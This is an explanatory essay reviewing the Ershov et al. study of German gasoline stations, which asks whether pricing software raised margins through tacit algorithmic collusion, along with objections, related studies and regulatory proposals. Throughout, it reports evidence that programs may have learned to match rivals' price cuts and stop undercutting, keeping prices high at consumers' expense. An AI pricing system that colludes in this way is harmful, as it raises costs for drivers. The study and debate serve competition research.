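"Adopted" is 0 before a station adopts and 1 afterwards, so β is the effect of adoption. The controls include the weather, the region's population and income, and the number of competitors nearby. With these controls, the estimate of β is negligible. The four researchers were not surprised, because adopters differed from other stations even before the software arrived and faced more competition. If a station buys the software because a rival has started to reduce its margin, its margin may not rise even if the software helps.

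They therefore used an instrument, the share of other stations in the same brand that had adopted the software by that month. Brands often train staff and subsidise equipment, as they did when electronic payment arrived in the 1990s, so a station is more likely to adopt when its head office is promoting the software. A head office has little reason to base a national decision on conditions at one station. In the December draft, a 10-percentage-point increase in the brand share made a station about 6.5 points more likely to adopt. Using the instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9% of the 8.3-cent average. This result depends on the instrument, since the simpler comparison found almost no effect.

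### Why stations without rivals matter

Pricing software can raise margins without affecting competition, for example by tracking wholesale costs more closely. A station with no rivals would benefit from that as much as any other, but it has no competitors to collude with. If margins rise only at stations with rivals, improvements like this are a poor explanation.

In the December draft, margins rose by 0.9 cents at adopters with rivals. At monopolists the estimate was 0.3 cents, which was not statistically significant, and their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents. This contrast is uncertain, partly because the standard error for monopolists is 0.5 cents, so a true effect of 0.9 cents is well within the margin of error. "Monopolist" also means only that a station is alone in its postal code. About 94% of all stations had a competitor within 5 kilometres, so at least half of the 2,094 monopolists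 must have had one. The four got similar results when they defined a monopolist as a station with no rival within 1 kilometre, but such a station could still have competitors slightly farther away.

Duopoly markets provide a more direct test. When only one of the two stations adopted, margins in the market did not change significantly. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 duopolies, so the margin estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 5.6 cents.

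The figures have changed from version to version:

| Version | Rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all stations in a small market adopt |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 draft | 9%, only in markets with rivals | 28% (duopolies) |
| December 2020 draft | 9% on average | 38% (duopolies) |
| 2023 summary | 15% on average | Almost 40% (duopolies and triopolies) |
| 2024 webinar | Only at stations with rivals | 30% (duopolies and triopolies) |

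Ershov gave the Marketing Science Institute webinar in July 2024, after the article was published. His description of the findings there matches the article's abstract, which gives no percentages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which presents the study as a case of collusion, still uses the August 2020 figures of 9% and 28%. The pattern of results has been more stable than the numbers, and a rise of "roughly 30 to 40% where everyone adopts" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

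### Signs that the software learned

Higher margins could mean that the programs were bad at competing or that they had learned not to compete. Ershov and his co-authors reasoned that bad programs would raise margins at once, while programs that had to learn would take time, as they did in Calvano's simulations. In the December draft, margins in duopolies where both stations adopted were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 5% level, and they conclude that margins took about a year to rise. The estimates are also consistent with a gradual rise from the start.

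A slow rise would also fit human collusion. Ershov and his co-authors point out that the vitamin cartels of the 1990s took several years to raise their prices. Station owners might also have taken a year to trust the software or find the right settings, although one vendor says 80–90% of owners keep the defaults.

When both stations in a duopoly had adopted the pricing software, the probability that one would match the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but the probability of matching a price increase did not rise. In markets without the software, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about three days a month. This practically stopped where both stations had adopted the software. Ershov and his co-authors infer that each program learned from the other's responses that a price cut would win no customers.

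Part of this finding follows from how the study identified adopters, because a faster response to rivals was one of the signs it used. This selection method cannot explain why stations matched cuts but not increases, or why they did so more often over time. The four researchers also found that margins still rose when they identified adopters without using response times.

It is less clear that the software could have learned to collude as Calvano's programs did, by trying out prices at random. The only detailed public description of a gasoline pricing program, from a2i Systems, mentions no such experiments. Ershov and his three co-authors acknowledge that the description reads more like "passive learning", in which a program adapts to its rivals' past behaviour, and that programs that learn this way and maximise immediate profit cannot reach a collusive outcome. They think programs that plan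 a sequence of prices might still reach one, because they can quickly see and respond to a rival's price changes.

In a legal disclaimer in both the December draft and the 2023 summary, the authors state that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or gasoline brand they name.

### Doubts about adoption and the instrument

*Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) rated the first version of the study as "weak positive" evidence and noted that it was unknown whether the stations used the same algorithm or different ones. The suppliers are also uncertain. Harrington (2024) cited the study and described a2i's software as widely adopted in Germany. But according to a footnote in the December draft, a2i told the four researchers it had never been active there, although the trade press had reported otherwise. Kalibrate, a competitor, did have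 contracts with German brands.

The four observed a change in pricing behaviour that looks like software adoption. They argue that mistakes in classifying stations probably make their estimates too low, since adopters they missed end up in the comparison group. They also considered whether a station might look like an adopter only because it was reacting to a rival that had adopted. If that happened often, both stations in a duopoly would nearly always seem to adopt together, but in 390 duopolies only one of the two stations ever seemed to adopt.

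A harder objection concerns the instrument. Suppose a brand's head office adopted a new pricing strategy in 2017 that made its stations change prices more often and also raised their margins. The brand's share of "adopters" would rise along with its margins, even if no station had bought any software. In 2015, for example, Shell promised its loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and two studies found that average prices quickly rose.

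Ershov and his co-authors dropped markets with Shell stations and got similar results. When they used their second instrument, the speed and reliability of local broadband, which a brand's strategy does not affect, the estimated rise in margins was somewhat larger. They also tested the adoption share of an unrelated brand, which should have no effect, and found none. That test makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a strategy specific to one brand.

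The broadband check is the most convincing reply, but it covers only the average effect. The broadband data don't distinguish between stations in the same postal code, so the duopoly result, the most striking in the study, relies on brand shares alone and has the least support. To instrument for both stations adopting, the researchers multiplied the two brands' adoption shares. If 30% of one brand's stations and 20% of the other's had adopted, the instrument would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. None of the five largest brands exceeded 40% adoption by the end of 2018, so the instrument never exceeded 0.16 for those brands.

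### Higher prices without collusion

Even if the software did raise margins, collusion may not be the reason. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) showed that simple algorithms can raise prices without collusion if some firms can change their prices more often than others. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) modelled a firm that commits to a fast algorithm and faces a slower rival that cares only about its current profit.

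Suppose the slower station sets its price once a day and earns €500 a day if both prices are high. If it undercuts, it earns money at a rate of €900 a day until the other station responds and €300 a day afterwards. If the fast station responds after six hours, the slower one earns a quarter of €900 plus three quarters of €300, or €450, so undercutting does not pay. If the response took 18 hours, the slower station would earn €750 by undercutting. The fast response is enough to keep the price high, even if the slower station is impatient and has no understanding with its rival. Brown and MacKay found that consumers can end up worse off than under collusion.

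In the December draft, Ershov and his co-authors responded to an earlier version of this theory. It predicts that prices rise most where one firm has better technology than the other, but they found no significant change in the margins of stations whose only rival had adopted an algorithm. The same finding counts against the 2025 model as an explanation for German margins. It leaves open what happens when both stations have algorithms, because Brown and MacKay's earlier work also implies that prices stay above the competitive level when firms commit to rules that react to each other. The slow rise in margins is more consistent with learning than with a rule that works from the first day, so the timing estimates matter even though they are imprecise.

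Evidence from another gasoline market is less favourable to Ershov and his co-authors. According to Brown and MacKay, Byrne and colleagues (2025) studied a retailer that could no longer see and respond to rivals' prices quickly because of a legal settlement, and found that differences in pricing speed raise prices.

### Evidence from online retail and from Germany since 2018

Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers who began using pricing software at first cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by nearly 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that others will follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

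Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, concludes from the evidence that low prices from algorithms do not last. That goes too far for online retail, where Musolff found that resetting was still relatively rare. But in both studies prices rose in markets with few sellers, and only after some time, so the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of the German result. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) confirmed Calvano's simulations by reproducing them in a different programming language, but that doesn't test what happened at gas stations. The German market has also changed. In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) report that by early 2026 stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day, compared with 6 to 9 in Ershov's data.

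Since 1 April 2026, a German law has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon. Jung and colleagues estimate that gasoline margins rose by 5–6 cents a litre after the change, while diesel margins showed no significant effect. The estimate is tentative because they had only two weeks of data on either side of the change and no unaffected stations for comparison, and because a war in Iran was disrupting fuel prices. They did not test for algorithms, but their result raises the possibility that predictable prices help stations coordinate, whether people or software set them. Stations can still cut prices at any hour, so software can match a rival's cut within minutes.

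### What Clark and Ershov propose

Clark and Ershov start from a gap in the law. In most countries, it is illegal for competing firms to agree on prices, and authorities look for communication as proof. A firm that buys pricing software on its own has made no such agreement, even if the software ends up colluding with a rival's.

Ershov and his coauthors think authorities should at least take a census of the pricing software that gas stations use. It would show whether competing stations buy from the same company. If they do, the company may be acting as the hub of a cartel, as plaintiffs alleged in American lawsuits over software for apartment rents and hotel rooms. If the stations use different programs, the problem is tacit collusion, which is much harder to prosecute. A census would also address the study's main weakness, because researchers would no longer have to guess which stations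 had adopted the software.

Clark and Ershov also suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. But a brief test of a new program would not reveal this behavior if the program learns it only after a year of competing against a particular rival, as the German data suggest.

Clark and Ershov's most far-reaching idea, which they take from Harrington and from Calvano's team, is to look at pricing rules instead of communication. An authority can examine a fixed rule in an algorithm's code and prohibit it, which it can't do with a rule that colluding people keep in their heads. But a program that learns may contain no line about punishing rivals, so an inspector would have to work out its strategy from its behaviour. Regulators would also need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition,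 because they usually want firms to match a rival's lower price. Clark and Ershov recognise part of this problem when they ask which parts of an algorithm go beyond the efficient use of data.

Others would judge pricing algorithms by different criteria. *Dynamic pricing algorithms consumer harm and regulatory response* (2022) argues that a focus on collusion is too narrow, since a single firm with a better algorithm can raise prices. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argued in comments to Canada's Competition Bureau that algorithms should be judged by whether the same conduct would be legal if a person did it. It cited the German research but maintained that software only amplifies the competition, or lack of it, already in a market. The finding that margins rose in small markets is compatible with that view.

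Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, was cautious in 2018. It wanted more evidence first, and suggested that if this emerged, firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. The German cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, has since warned that detailed reports on wholesale fuel prices make tacit collusion more likely, but that warning was not about pricing software. According to Rengier and Preetz (2026), in *Tackling High Fuel Prices*, the cartel office can now impose remedies as strong as splitting up a company when an industry inquiry finds that competition is not working. This power could in principle be used against tacit collusion by software.

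Competition authorities have mainly encountered the study in seminars and consultations, and none appears to have based a case on it. In his 2024 webinar for an audience interested in marketing, Ershov again described the effect on competition as significant and ended with the implications for managers.
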